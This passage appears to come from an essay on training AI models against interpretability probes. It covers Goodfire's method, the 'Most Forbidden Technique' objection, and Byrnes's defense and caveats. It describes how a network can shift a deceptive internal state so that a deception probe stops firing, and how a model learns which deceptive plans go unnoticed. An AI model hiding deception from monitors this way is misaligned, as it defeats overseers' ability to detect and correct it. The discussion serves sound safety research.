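The objection to Goodfire's method, that training on a measure of readability makes the measure unreliable, predates the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, stated it in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools the "Most Forbidden Technique".

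A small example shows how easily a network can evade a probe. Suppose the probe detects deception by reading the first of two units, and training penalises a high reading. A deceptive state is (1, 0). If the network moves it to (0, 1) and adjusts the next layer to match, it behaves exactly as before, but the reading falls from 1 to 0. Both arrangements perform equally well on the task, so even a slight penalty favours the second.

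Concept bottlenecks are also trained on measures of readability. Leakage is a milder form of the same failure, in which a variable predicts its label correctly but also carries other information. Three of the four measures that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B correspond to losses it used in training. The fourth, the match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, does not, so it is the most informative.

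Steven Byrnes replies to the general worry in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees that the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but argues that the danger depends on which part of a system receives the signal. He gives the example of compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its learned model of the world. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants while events continue to update what they believe.

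An AI system could be divided similarly. A probe would read the part that models the world, and the resulting reward would train only the part that evaluates plans, so no gradient from the reward would train the world-model to hide deception from the probe. Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations used a related safeguard, in which the probe read a frozen copy of the model.

Byrnes later added the caveat that the system may already have two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. If it happens to try the other, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The system then learns which plans go unnoticed, even though its world-model has not learned to hide anything. A frozen copy has a similar weakness, because the model being trained can still learn to write text that the copy misjudges.

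Dividing today's networks this way is also hard because language models do not keep beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests using gradient routing to send the reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but notes that such weights may not exist and that creating them might reduce performance.

Another commenter describes a method whose feedback favours readable text. An automated process improves a model's prompt instead of its weights, and researchers read the finished prompt to see what the system has learned. The model has to be able to interpret the prompt to follow it, which should keep the wording clear to people as well, at least with current models. Nobody penalises the prompt's contents during training, so training creates no pressure to disguise them.
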